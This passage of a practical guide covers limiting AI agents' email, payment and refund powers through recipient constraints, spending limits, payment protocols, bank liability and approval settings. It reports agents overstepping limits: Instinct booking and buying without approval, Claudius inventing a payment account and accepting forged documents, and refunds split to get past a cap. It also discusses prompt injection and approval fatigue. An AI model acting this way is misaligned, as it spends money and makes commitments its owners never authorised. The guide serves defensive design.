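Delayed sending gives staff time to cancel a message. With a one-hour delay, about 10 of the distributor's messages would be waiting at once, few enough for the clerk to skim. The delay helps only if she looks at the queue more than once an hour. If she goes home at 5:30 p.m., a message written at 6 p.m. leaves unseen at 7 p.m. The firm could hold evening messages until morning, but suppliers would then lose the evening replies that were a reason for letting the agent send. Or it might let only the fixed templates go out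 at night.

The delay also has to be longer than any automatic check takes. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says that 99% of events reach the company's exportable logs within 30 minutes. A monitoring program that reads those logs could stop a message held for an hour, but might miss one held for ten minutes.

Attachments need stricter rules than text, because one file can hold a whole price list. The distributor could block attachments by default and allow only statements that the accounting system produced for the supplier receiving them. The program should compare the supplier number in the file with the recipient's. A filter that looks only for uploaded files would miss links to shared documents and older messages quoted below a reply. If the finance manager wrote "don't pay them until they complain" earlier in the thread, the agent could send her remark to the supplier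 without attaching anything.

The sender's name should show that the sender is an agent. A supplier who sees "Accounts assistant (automated)" knows to expect certain kinds of mistake, and the message can include the clerk's phone number for anything urgent. Cursor's agent signed itself "Sam", which made an invented policy look like an employee's answer. Truell later said the company had begun labelling AI responses in its email support. A labelled message can still be unwelcome, as the email to Pike was, even though it named an AI model as its author.

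### OpenAI's Connector Action Constraints

OpenAI's controls for workspace agents show how a recipient limit works and where it stops. The company introduced the feature as Connector Action Constraints and now calls it action constraints. A constraint limits the arguments that an agent can put in a tool call, such as the address in an email. OpenAI describes the process for setting one up:

1. The person building the agent opens a connected app and describes the restriction in ordinary language, for example that the agent may email only addresses at one company.
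2. The software turns the description into a rule.
3. The builder reviews the rule and saves it to the agent.

Administrators have a similar control for the whole workspace. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) calls it parameter constraints and gives the example of a `send_email` action whose `to:` field accepts only addresses at an approved domain. The system enforces the rule deterministically, regardless of the model's judgement. The model can also consider the rule before it proposes a call, so it can explain the restriction to the user and suggest an alternative.

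Restricting the `to:` field to approved addresses would therefore stop the agent from sending the distributor's mail to any other address, even if the model obeyed a planted instruction to do so.

Constraints restrict the agent's requests but do not filter the data that comes back. In OpenAI's example, a builder blocks searches for the word "confidential", but a different search can still return an email containing that word. Similarly, if the distributor blocked searches for "payroll", a search for a supplier's name might still return a message in which the finance manager mentions somebody's salary. The agent could then repeat the salary in a reply to a permitted recipient. To keep information from the agent, the firm has to keep it out of the connected mailbox. OpenAI also warns that limits on an app's actions do not necessarily restrict what ChatGPT retrieves from synced data, which it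 has copied and indexed in advance.

Another weakness is that these rules can leave gaps. A rule for the `to:` field may not apply to people who are copied in, and a rule for `send_email` may not apply to separate actions for replying, forwarding or inviting guests to a calendar event. OpenAI handles file sharing separately, with a constraint on the `share_file` action. None of the examples in its guide or whitepaper limits the number of messages, so a firm needs another way to control volume.

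The builder should read the generated rule carefully, because a loose pattern can allow the wrong domain. A rule that only checks that an address contains `acme.com` will also accept an address at `acme.com.example.net`, which someone else may control. The administrator should test the rule with a lookalike address that the firm owns, trying it once in each field and through each action that can send messages.

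The distributor should also set its most important recipient rule at the workspace level and use constraints on individual agents to narrow it further. OpenAI lets an agent's owner give colleagues permission to edit the agent, and editors can configure supported apps and publish new versions. An editor might loosen an agent's constraint to get a task finished.

### When an agent's words bind the company

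A message can create obligations for a company by forming a contract or by misleading someone who relies on it. The details vary by jurisdiction, and few courts have considered AI agents that send email.

In nearly every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. If a supplier offers 500 cartons at a new price and the distributor's agent replies "we accept", the firm may have bought the cartons. An internal rule against accepting offers might not help, because the supplier could not have known about it. Courts in common-law countries generally ask what a reasonable recipient would have understood. A supplier that knew the message was a mistake usually cannot take advantage of it.

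Some users agree in advance to let an agent send messages on its own. Libero's *L'assistente AI Instinct e i rischi strutturali per la privacy degli utenti* reports that Instinct's terms of use authorise it to enter into binding transactions in the user's name. A firm should look for such a clause before connecting an agent to a company mailbox.

The best-known case on misleading statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. As AI Global Tech (2025) recounts, Jake Moffatt contacted the airline after his grandmother died, and its chatbot told him that he could buy a regular ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

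The tribunal rejected that defence and found negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate and carelessly made, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Another page of the airline's website gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one page against another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

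The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also concerns a consumer using a website chatbot, and a court might expect a commercial supplier to be more careful than a consumer. Its reasoning still fits an agent that sends email. If the distributor's agent wrongly tells a supplier that an order is confirmed, and the supplier pays for materials as a result, the supplier could try to prove the same five points.

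Two later German rulings also held companies responsible for automated statements. In February 2024, the Kiel Regional Court found a business information company liable for publishing a false report about another firm, although software had produced the report without human involvement. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok made a false claim on X about the funding of the campaign group Campact. Both cases involved false statements about an organisation rather than promises to a customer.

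Vogel notes that companies in California can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, removed that defence for those who developed, modified or used the system. A claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and a company can still argue, for example, that its agent did not cause the loss.

A footer saying that automated messages may contain errors could make it harder for a recipient to claim that it reasonably relied on one, but a firm should not depend on it. The distributor can reduce the risk more directly by preventing its agent from accepting offers, agreeing to prices or admitting that it owes a disputed sum. The agent can use templates that state what the accounting system shows, such as "scheduled for 14 March", without promising that the money will arrive. The distributor should also keep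 a copy of each message with the data the agent used, in case a supplier disputes what the message said.

### Rules on bulk commercial messages

A company has to follow the same rules for advertising emails whether an employee or an agent sends them. The main requirements differ by jurisdiction.

| Jurisdiction and law | Consent before sending | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|
| United States, CAN-SPAM Act | Not generally required, even for individuals | Honest sender details and subject line, a postal address, and an opt-out that takes effect within 10 business days |
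| Canada, Anti-Spam Legislation | Required, though an existing business relationship can imply it | Sender's identity and contact details, and an opt-out that takes effect within 10 business days |
| United Kingdom, Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations | Required for individuals and sole traders, with an exception for existing customers; not required for companies | Sender's identity and a valid address for opting out |
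| European Union, ePrivacy Directive | Required for individuals, with an exception for existing customers; member states set the rules for companies | Sender's identity and a valid address for opting out |

The recipients' location matters, so a US distributor that emails customers in Canada may need their consent. Calls and texts have separate rules. In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts automated marketing calls and texts, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that the Act's limits on artificial voices cover AI-generated ones.

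An ordinary reply about an invoice is not advertising, so it falls largely outside these rules. The rules could apply if an agent added a special offer to a routine message, which is another reason to use fixed templates. The distributor's notice about delivery charges would probably count as service information unless the agent turned it into a promotion.

A customer may opt out by replying "please stop sending me these" instead of clicking a link, and the agent has to recognise this as an opt-out request. The agent can add names to the opt-out list, but only a person should be able to remove them. The sending program, rather than the model, should check the list before every campaign.

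## Giving an agent authority over bills, refunds and purchases

Permission to spend money often appears on a settings page as a single item called "billing" or "payments", which combines at least eight powers with very different risks. One of the most dangerous is the power to change a supplier's bank details, although using it moves no money.

### Eight powers within billing access

| Power | Error it permits | Useful control |
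|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | The agent copies the wrong amount, currency or account number | A program compares the figures with the order and the supplier record |
| Match an invoice to an order | The agent passes a bill for goods that never arrived | The match must include the delivery record |
| Propose a payment | A wrong or duplicate payment joins the list for approval | The list shows the invoice and order beside each payment |
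| Pay an existing supplier | Money leaves twice, too early or in the wrong amount | The payment program refuses a second payment for the same invoice |
| Change bank details | Every later payment goes to the wrong account | A person phones the supplier on a number already on file |
| Add a supplier | The firm pays a false company, or lists a real one twice | A person confirms that the company exists and has supplied something |
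| Issue a refund | A customer receives too much, or money that the firm does not owe | Total refunds cannot exceed what the customer paid |
| Buy something new | The firm commits itself to goods that it does not need | The agent chooses from an approved list within a budget |

An agent that can only read, match and propose cannot move money. Suppose the distributor orders 100 cartons, and the supplier delivers 80 but bills for 100. If the agent wrongly proposes paying the invoice in full, the finance manager can still catch the mistake before she releases the payment.

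Once the agent can pay, even a minor technical fault can cost money. For example, the connection to the bank might time out just after the bank accepts a payment. The agent receives an error, assumes the payment failed and pays again. A payment program can prevent this by attaching the supplier's name and invoice number to every payment and refusing any payment that repeats both.

An agent's purchases are harder to check than its bill payments. The firm can compare an invoice with an order that somebody placed earlier, but when the agent decides what the firm needs, there may be nothing to compare its decision with.

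### Why one agent should not change bank details and release payment

A common fraud against accounts departments starts with an email that seems to come from a supplier and announces a new bank account. If the distributor's agent treats the email as genuine and can edit supplier records, it replaces the real account number with the criminal's. If it can also make payments, it then sends the $2,000 due on the next invoice to the criminal.

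The usual checks would not catch this. The supplier, the amount and the order are all genuine, and the account number on the payment matches the supplier record because the agent changed that record.

One wrong edit can also affect many payments. If the supplier sends five invoices a week, averaging $2,000 each, four weeks of payments to the wrong account come to $40,000. The distributor would still have to pay the supplier, and would have to try to recover the first payments from the bank or the criminal. A limit on each payment would not reduce the loss, since every payment is of a normal size.

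The distributor should therefore let the agent flag a request for new bank details but leave the change to a person. That person should phone the supplier on a number from an earlier contract, because a false email may include a false phone number. The payment program can also hold all payments to a changed account for a few days and alert a second member of staff.

Splitting the two jobs between two agents does not solve the problem if the payment agent relies on records that the other agent can edit, as in the earlier example. Permission to add suppliers creates a similar risk, because an agent that cannot edit an existing record could create a second one for the same company with the criminal's account number, and pay that account instead.

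### Refunds under a broad billing scope

Some billing systems offer only a single scope that covers every change. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) gives the example of a customer support agent whose job is to issue small goodwill refunds. The only scope available is `billing:write`, so the developer grants it. The agent can now issue refunds of any size, replace any customer's payment method and cancel any subscription.

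In Auth0's hypothetical example, a user asks for a full refund on a $10,000 order, and the agent issues it. The agent's scope covers refunds without limiting the amount, so the billing system doesn't block it. The record looks the same as that of any legitimate refund. Auth0 has a commercial interest here because it sells access controls, but a firm can easily check its own billing system for the same weakness.

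Auth0's remedy is to have a separate authorization program check the amount before the agent gets access to the refund function.

1. An administrator stores a limit for the agent, such as $50.
2. The agent proposes a refund of $75.
3. The runtime sends the proposed amount to the authorization program.
4. The program compares $75 with the stored $50 and refuses.
5. The runtime asks a person for approval instead of requesting a token for the refund.

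The stored limit takes precedence if the request also contains one. Otherwise, an agent could raise its own limit by including a higher figure in its request.

The rule in the example applies to each refund separately, so an agent that could not refund $10,000 at once could issue 200 refunds of $50 on the same order. It could do this without bad intentions, since splitting a refund is an obvious way to finish the task when the full amount fails. The distributor should check the total refunded on each order and each customer's account. It should also send refunds only to the card or account that made the original payment, so that a person who tricks the agent cannot direct the money elsewhere.

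### Limits per payment, supplier, period and purpose

The same arithmetic applies to bills. Suppose the distributor starts cautiously by limiting its agent to $1,000 per payment. A connection fault then makes the agent pay one $900 invoice 40 times in a day. Every payment is within the limit, but the total is $36,000.

A daily limit of $5,000 would stop the agent after five payments, at $4,500, because a sixth would bring the total to $5,400. If nobody noticed for two days, the loss would be $9,000.

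The next table compares four limits. In the middle columns, the agent makes 40 wrong payments of $900 in one day, either all to one courier company or each to a different one.

| Limit | Loss with one supplier | Loss with 40 suppliers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per payment | $36,000 | $36,000 | The number of payments is unlimited |
| $2,000 per supplier per week | $1,800 | $36,000 | Small losses can spread across many suppliers |
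| $5,000 per day in total | $4,500 | $4,500 | The agent can start again the next day |
| $3,000 per month for courier bills | $2,700 | $2,700 | Payments with another label do not count |

A limit per supplier suits regular bills, because the firm can base it on what that supplier normally charges. It also restricts the damage if a supplier's bank details are changed. But it offers little protection if the agent can add suppliers, since each new supplier gets its own limit.

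A limit per period is the only limit in the table that caps the total regardless of the cause. If a $5,000 daily limit resets at midnight, an agent could spend $5,000 just before midnight and another $5,000 just after. A limit that covers the previous 24 hours prevents this. The payment program should count each payment when the agent submits it rather than when the bank settles it. Otherwise, the agent could submit dozens of payments before the total changes.

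A separate spending limit for each purpose prevents the agent from using money meant for one kind of expense on another. This works only if something other than the agent decides the purpose. If the agent labels its own payments, it can file a courier bill under "office supplies" when the courier budget runs out. The program should take the purpose from the order or the supplier record.

The distributor would do best to combine these limits, though people would have to handle everything above them. A daily limit of $5,000 covers only 5% of the distributor's $100,000 in daily invoices, which is reasonable for a trial but would save little work. The firm could later raise the limit to the $20,000 in the earlier example.

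### Spending that avoids the payment check

Annica Benning's assistant, Instinct, booked dinner on an evening when she was busy and also bought her a bikini. Mint reports that she had returned a swimsuit to an online shop and asked the agent to suggest alternatives from the site. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but the shop emailed her to confirm the purchase, and she could not cancel the order.

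Benning says Instinct sends an approval link for anything it buys with a credit card. This purchase used store credit from her return, so it didn't trigger the check. Her account is the only evidence of what happened inside the product, but it fits the result. The approval requirement depended on the payment method, although the customer cared about the decision to buy.

An office has several equivalents of store credit. The distributor may have credit notes from suppliers, a prepaid balance with a courier, or airline points. It also buys most of its stock on account, ordering now and paying in 30 days. A payment limit would not stop an agent from ordering $10,000 of packaging on account, because the order is not a payment. By the time the invoice arrives, the goods are in the warehouse and the distributor owes the money.

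A booking can create a debt in the same way. Vogel relays a Forbes report about the investor Jason Yeh, who asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table instead, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. The agent caused the loss by accepting the restaurant's terms, without making a purchase.

For this reason, the distributor should require approval for any step that commits it to paying, including orders, bookings, renewals and free trials that turn into paid subscriptions. An administrator can test the rule with a cheap order paid from a credit balance. If the order goes through without approval, the check covers only some ways of paying.

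### How a payment carries the agent's authority

When an agent pays with its owner's ordinary card or login, the payment looks as if the owner made it. As a result, PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes, a bank may know what a shopping agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorised. In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, a speaker named Athinathan says a bank needs to confirm that it has the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission, and that the customer intended what the agent did.

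Three payment methods partly achieve this. The oldest is the restricted virtual card, a card number that a firm creates for one use. The firm sets a spending limit and an expiry date, and some issuers also let it name the permitted merchant or type of merchant. When the agent enters the number at a checkout, the merchant asks the issuer to authorise the charge, and the issuer checks the request against the firm's rules before accepting or declining it.

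Virtual cards are already widely used, and merchants need nothing special to accept them. They suit the distributor's small online purchases. But the issuer receives only the merchant's name and the amount, usually without a list of what the agent bought. If the agent orders the wrong printer from a permitted shop at a permitted price, the charge goes through. In a dispute, the card record can show that the charge was within the firm's rules, but not what the clerk asked for.

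Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to record the user's request to the agent. Google published it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 payment and technology companies. The protocol uses mandates, which are statements signed with a cryptographic key, so any later change to the text invalidates the signature.

1. If the buyer will be away, she signs an intent mandate, which sets out what the agent may buy and under what conditions, such as a maximum price and an expiry date.
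2. The agent finds a product, and the merchant signs a cart that lists the exact items and price.
3. If the buyer is present, she approves the cart and signs it, which produces a cart mandate. If she is away, the agent proceeds under the intent mandate.
4. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the buyer was present.

In a dispute, the parties can compare the signed cart with what the merchant delivered and, if the buyer was away, with her instructions. This is much better evidence than a card record. It is strongest when the buyer signed the exact cart. If she signed a loose instruction such as "order more packaging if it's cheap", the parties could still argue about what she meant. The signature also proves little if the agent can use the buyer's key without her.

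The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe also released in September 2025, limits what a merchant can charge.

1. The buyer chooses a product in a chat, and the merchant returns the total price with tax and delivery.
2. The buyer selects a card and confirms the purchase.
3. The company that runs the assistant sends the card details to a payment provider, along with an allowance that names the merchant, the maximum amount, the currency, the checkout session and an expiry time.
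4. The provider returns a delegated payment token, which stands for the card but works only within the allowance.
5. The assistant passes the token to the merchant, who uses it to charge the card.

The assistant never gives the merchant the card number, and a leaked token would be of little use to anyone else. The token can prove which merchant could charge the buyer, up to what amount, and until when. It does not contain her signature on the cart, so evidence of what she agreed to must come from the records of the assistant's operator and the merchant.

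| Method | What it can prove after a dispute | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted virtual card | The charge met the firm's limits | What the agent ordered, and on whose request |
| AP2 mandates | What the buyer signed and what the merchant offered | What a loose instruction meant, and who controlled the key |
| Delegated payment token | The merchant, amount and time that the token allowed | Whether the operator's record of the buyer's consent is accurate |

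Both protocols depend on support from merchants and payment companies. OpenAI first used the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT, but in March 2026 it shifted its focus to helping people find products and let merchants use their own checkouts. In November 2026, the panel PYMNTS covered at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company, was still discussing how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated. Neither protocol would help much with the distributor's main task, because its suppliers send invoices and expect bank transfers.

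### Anthropic's Project Vend

Anthropic's Project Vend is one of the best-known tests of an agent that controls prices, purchases and refunds together. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. It could also search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

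The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. When customers asked for tungsten cubes, Claudius bought a batch and sold them at a loss. It gave a discount to anyone who argued for one, and it kept a 25% discount for Anthropic employees although they made up nearly all of its customers. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

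The invented account resembles the false bank details in the supplier fraud, except that no criminal was involved. An agent can make up an account number by itself, so the payment program should take account numbers only from records that a person has checked.

Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025, which extended the business to New York and London. The researchers made several changes:

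- They replaced the original model with newer ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5.
- They gave Claudius a customer database and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost.
- They let it create payment links, so it could collect money before ordering.
- They required it to check prices and delivery times before it made a customer an offer.
- They added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and set targets.

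The shop largely stopped losing money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to the procedures, which raised prices and lengthened waiting times but made both more realistic. This is plausible, but the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the procedures from that of better models.

The chief executive, Seymour Cash, was less useful. After it arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and about half as many free items. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the amount of store credit. Both cost the shop more than a discount on the same item, so a manager tracking only discounts would have wrongly thought that spending was under control.

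Claudius also remained easy to manipulate. In a related test at the Wall Street Journal, reporters persuaded a version of the agent to give away most of its stock, including a games console. When Andon Labs added Seymour Cash to restore order, the reporters produced false documents about a board decision, and both agents accepted them. The machine lost hundreds of dollars.

These results come from small shops whose customers enjoyed testing the agent, and from 2025 models that newer ones have surpassed, so they are a poor guide to how often a current agent would overpay a supplier. They are better evidence about design. Claudius did better once it could see what each item cost and had a fixed procedure to follow. A second agent that reads the same false documents is not an independent check, so the distributor should not let one agent approve another's refunds or payments.

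### The October 2026 dispute over agents inside bank accounts

In autumn 2026, many people began using personal agents that could log in to websites for them, and some gave these agents their bank passwords. On 13 October, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not allow outside agents to act inside customers' accounts. He called such access "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". According to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026), agents can still read some data, such as balances, through a connector like Plaid, which shares account information with the customer's consent. They cannot send money or pay bills, and the bank has set no date for changing this.

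The brokerage Charles Schwab took a similar position three days later. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it was blocking agents that tried to move clients' money, including Meta's Muse. He said this happened 10 to 20 times a week, which suggests that few clients were trying. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* quotes him on his concern: "We can't control it, the client can't control it". Schwab plans to offer connections that let an agent check balances and do research without moving money.

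Citigroup also refused to let outside agents log in. Wells Fargo allowed them to log in at the customer's risk, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

Later that month, Axios reported that large banks had detected agents operating in customers' accounts. Madison Mills, an Axios reporter, told CBS that many customers had given an agent their password, against the bank's terms. She said some agents seemed to have taken actions nobody had authorised, but that they were not hacking accounts or emptying them. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no unauthorised agent activity.

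CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* quotes a statement by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who objected to any comparison with cyberattacks. He distinguished agents that a customer has authorised from rogue ones, and said most of the reported activity came from authorised agents. It might break a bank's terms, but he said it was "in no way" a cyberattack. He thought banks should support authorised agents.

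The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Sacks also said that banks could limit agents to read-only access, and that full access with a customer's credentials "is a different risk category". JPMorgan and Schwab already allow or plan read-only connections. The main disagreement is whether an agent can move money with the customer's permission alone or also needs the bank's.

The banks have a good technical argument. An agent that logs in with a customer's password has all of the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record, so the bank cannot tell the agent from the customer. A speaker named Ward told American Banker that he had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish them from him. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports a warning from the Bank Policy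 Institute, which represents banks, that a successful prompt injection could let a fraudster empty an account. The institute said that models' resistance to such attacks was "not nearly good enough".

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. National Law Review cites a warning from Torsten Slok, chief economist of Apollo Global Management, that agents could move household savings from accounts paying about 0.1% interest to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. One estimate puts the cost to banks at $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is itself testing a tool called Smart Cash that moves customers' money to earn more interest. The commercial motive could explain why the bank is in no hurry to build safe access for competitors' agents, though the security argument may still be right.

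### Who bears the loss when a customer shared the credentials

By late November, several banks had changed their terms to make customers bear the loss. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November, as PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported. They treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer and state that the bank has no duty to monitor agents. JPMorgan's new agreement, which applies from 1 January 2027, treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own.

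TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports similar changes at Citibank, PNC and Citizens, and says customers would be responsible even if somebody hacked the agent. Citibank's terms apply only to agents from other companies, so customers who use the bank's own AI tools take on no extra liability.

In the United States, federal law limits what a consumer can lose through an unauthorised electronic transfer, and a bank's terms cannot remove that protection. The outcome therefore depends largely on what the law counts as unauthorised. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers (reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*), a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

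The definition excludes a transfer by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, lists debit cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer among access devices, which seems to cover an online banking password.

Suppose a customer gives an agent her password and asks it to pay a $90 phone bill, and the agent sends $900. The law firm Goodwin concludes in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that the law presumes such a transfer to be authorised, even if the agent went beyond what the customer intended. A banking source in NDTV's *Top US Banks Block AI Agents* takes the same view. The customer would probably lose the extra $810 unless the phone company returned it.

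To limit further losses under the exception, she has to notify the bank. Disconnecting the agent or complaining to its maker does not meet the rule's condition. She should also change her password.

Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, under which a payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. A person has apparent authority when the customer's own conduct makes it reasonable for others to believe that person acts for her. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, but notes that the law also lets consumers dispute some purchases of goods. A card may therefore give consumers a way to seek a refund that a bank transfer does not.

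Regulation E refers to a "person" who received the access device, and its drafters did not have software agents in mind, so it is unclear how the rule applies to them. It is also unclear how a court would treat a transfer that a criminal caused by planting instructions for the agent to read. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September that AI companies should be liable for what they build. At a Senate hearing in November, Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to say who should be responsible for a rogue agent's transfer and referred to "a lot of unanswered questions".

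These consumer protections for bank transfers would not help the distributor, because Regulation E covers accounts that people hold for personal or household purposes. States govern business transfers under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) includes among the laws that can decide whether an agent's payment counts as its owner's. The bank and the firm generally agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the firm may be responsible even for a payment it did not authorise, unless it proves that whoever made the payment did not get access through the firm. That would be difficult to prove if the firm had given its agent the login.

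The distributor should therefore never give the agent the finance manager's bank login. As Ward pointed out, corporate treasury systems already give software limited, logged authority over money. The distributor could ask its bank for a separate credential that expires, works only for payments to existing suppliers, and has a daily limit enforced by the bank. It should also keep the invoice, the order, the agent's request and any approval with the record of each payment, because in a dispute the bank's log may show only that $2,000 was sent to a listed account using a valid credential.

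## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

Limits on recipients and spending reduce the damage the distributor's agent can do, but it can still make mistakes within those limits. An approval setting gives a person the chance to stop some of them. Each request takes somebody's time, though, and people who get too many may stop reading them, so the firm has to decide which actions should require approval.

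### ChatGPT's approval settings

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for connected apps, although which ones a user sees depends on the account and the app.

| Setting | What ChatGPT does without asking | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing | It asks before reading or changing anything |
| Allow read actions | Reads information | It asks before making changes |
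| Allow low-risk actions | Anything it rates as low-risk | It may ask for confirmation or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Anything the app supports | None |

OpenAI says an action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include sending an email or invitation, editing a record and making a purchase, so most of what the distributor's agent does beyond reading could count as higher risk. OpenAI's guide gives no exact dividing line between low and higher risk, so the administrator should test each kind of action before relying on the low-risk setting.

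When ChatGPT asks for approval, it shows a card describing the proposed action. The user can allow or decline that action, and may also be able to click "Allow low-risk actions" or "Always allow", which also approve future actions. A clerk who only wants to finish one calendar entry could click one of these and remove the approval check from many later actions.

Company accounts have fewer of these shortcuts. On a personal account, the user chooses the setting and can sometimes click "Always allow". OpenAI does not offer members of a managed workspace "Always allow" as a lasting permission, and workspace policy may determine when they see a prompt. The standard settings for a whole account or workspace do not include "Allow all actions", although it may be available for a single app or connection.

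Workspace agents, which staff build and share for repeated tasks, have their own settings. OpenAI's default for actions that change something is "Always ask". Depending on the app, the builder can switch them to "Never ask" or use "Custom" to set a rule for particular actions. "Custom" would suit the distributor, because the agent could save drafts freely but ask before sending one.

In an ordinary chat, "Always ask" requires approval for reading as well as for changes, but in a workspace agent it requires approval only for changes. A clerk who can't click "Always allow" in her own chats might still use a shared agent whose builder chose "Never ask", unless workspace policy prevents it. The administrator should therefore check the settings for both chats and agents.

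Defaults can also change after a firm has chosen a product. Anthropic announced in a 22 October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start new sessions in auto mode from the following week. In this mode, an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. Enterprise administrators will get an email before auto mode becomes their organisation's default.

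### What the 93% approval rate measures

The best-known evidence against asking for approval every time comes from Claude Code, which used to ask users by default before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, but it doesn't give the number of users, the period covered or the share of requests that should have been refused. In August 2026, Anthropic published a newer figure of 97%.

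Anthropic links these rates to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if most requests were harmless. Suppose 1% of the distributor's drafts are wrong and the clerk never rejects a good one. If she catches every error, she approves 99% of the drafts. If she catches 80% of errors, she approves 99.2%, and if she never reads a draft, she approves 100%. The approval rate is therefore almost the same for a clerk who catches every mistake and one who lets them all go out.

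Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may think harder about plans, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. A user might reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently.

A better test is to show people an action they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

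The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than an employee handling her firm's money. Anthropic also uses the result to promote its automated alternative. The decline during a session is still a warning for a firm that expects one clerk to check 80 drafts a day.

If a firm asks for approval too often, people may also switch the prompts off entirely, and they become more likely to do so with experience. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

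### What review costs and catches at the distributor

If the clerk spends 30 seconds reading each of the agent's 80 daily drafts, review takes 40 minutes a day, not counting the time to open and send them. With a 1% error rate, 0.8 drafts a day are wrong on average. If she catches 80% of the errors, about one wrong message still goes out every six days.

The next table compares this with a clerk who catches only 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's testers. It assumes 250 working days a year.

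| Result | Catches 80% of errors | Catches 13.6% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong messages sent per day | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Wrong messages stopped per year | 160 | 27 |
| Reading time per error caught | About 1 hour | About 6 hours |

Either clerk spends about 167 hours a year reading drafts. If her time costs $30 an hour, each error costs about $31 to catch at the higher rate and $184 at the lower one. That is too much for a misspelled name, but it may be worth paying to stop a false promise or the disclosure of a supplier's prices.

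The same reviewing time is much better spent on payments. With 50 payments a day and a 1% error rate, an average of 0.5 payments a day are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of them stops an average of $800 in wrong payments a day, before any recoveries. Even if she spent five minutes on each payment, the work would take just over four hours a day and cost $125.

Reviewing drafts can also catch a repeated error early. If every draft contains the same error, a clerk with only a 13.6% chance of noticing it in each one has about a 95% chance of noticing it within 20 drafts. This assumes that her chance of noticing the error stays the same after she has missed it. A false payment date may look just as plausible the twentieth time, so she needs to check some dates against the accounting system.

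The 80% catch rate is an assumption, and the distributor should measure its own. Each day, the program that holds the drafts could add a draft with a known error and block it from going out, even if the clerk approves it. The clerk should know that these tests happen, but not which drafts are tests. If she caught 40 of 50 planted errors, her true rate would probably be between 67% and 89%.

### The Muse keyboard sale

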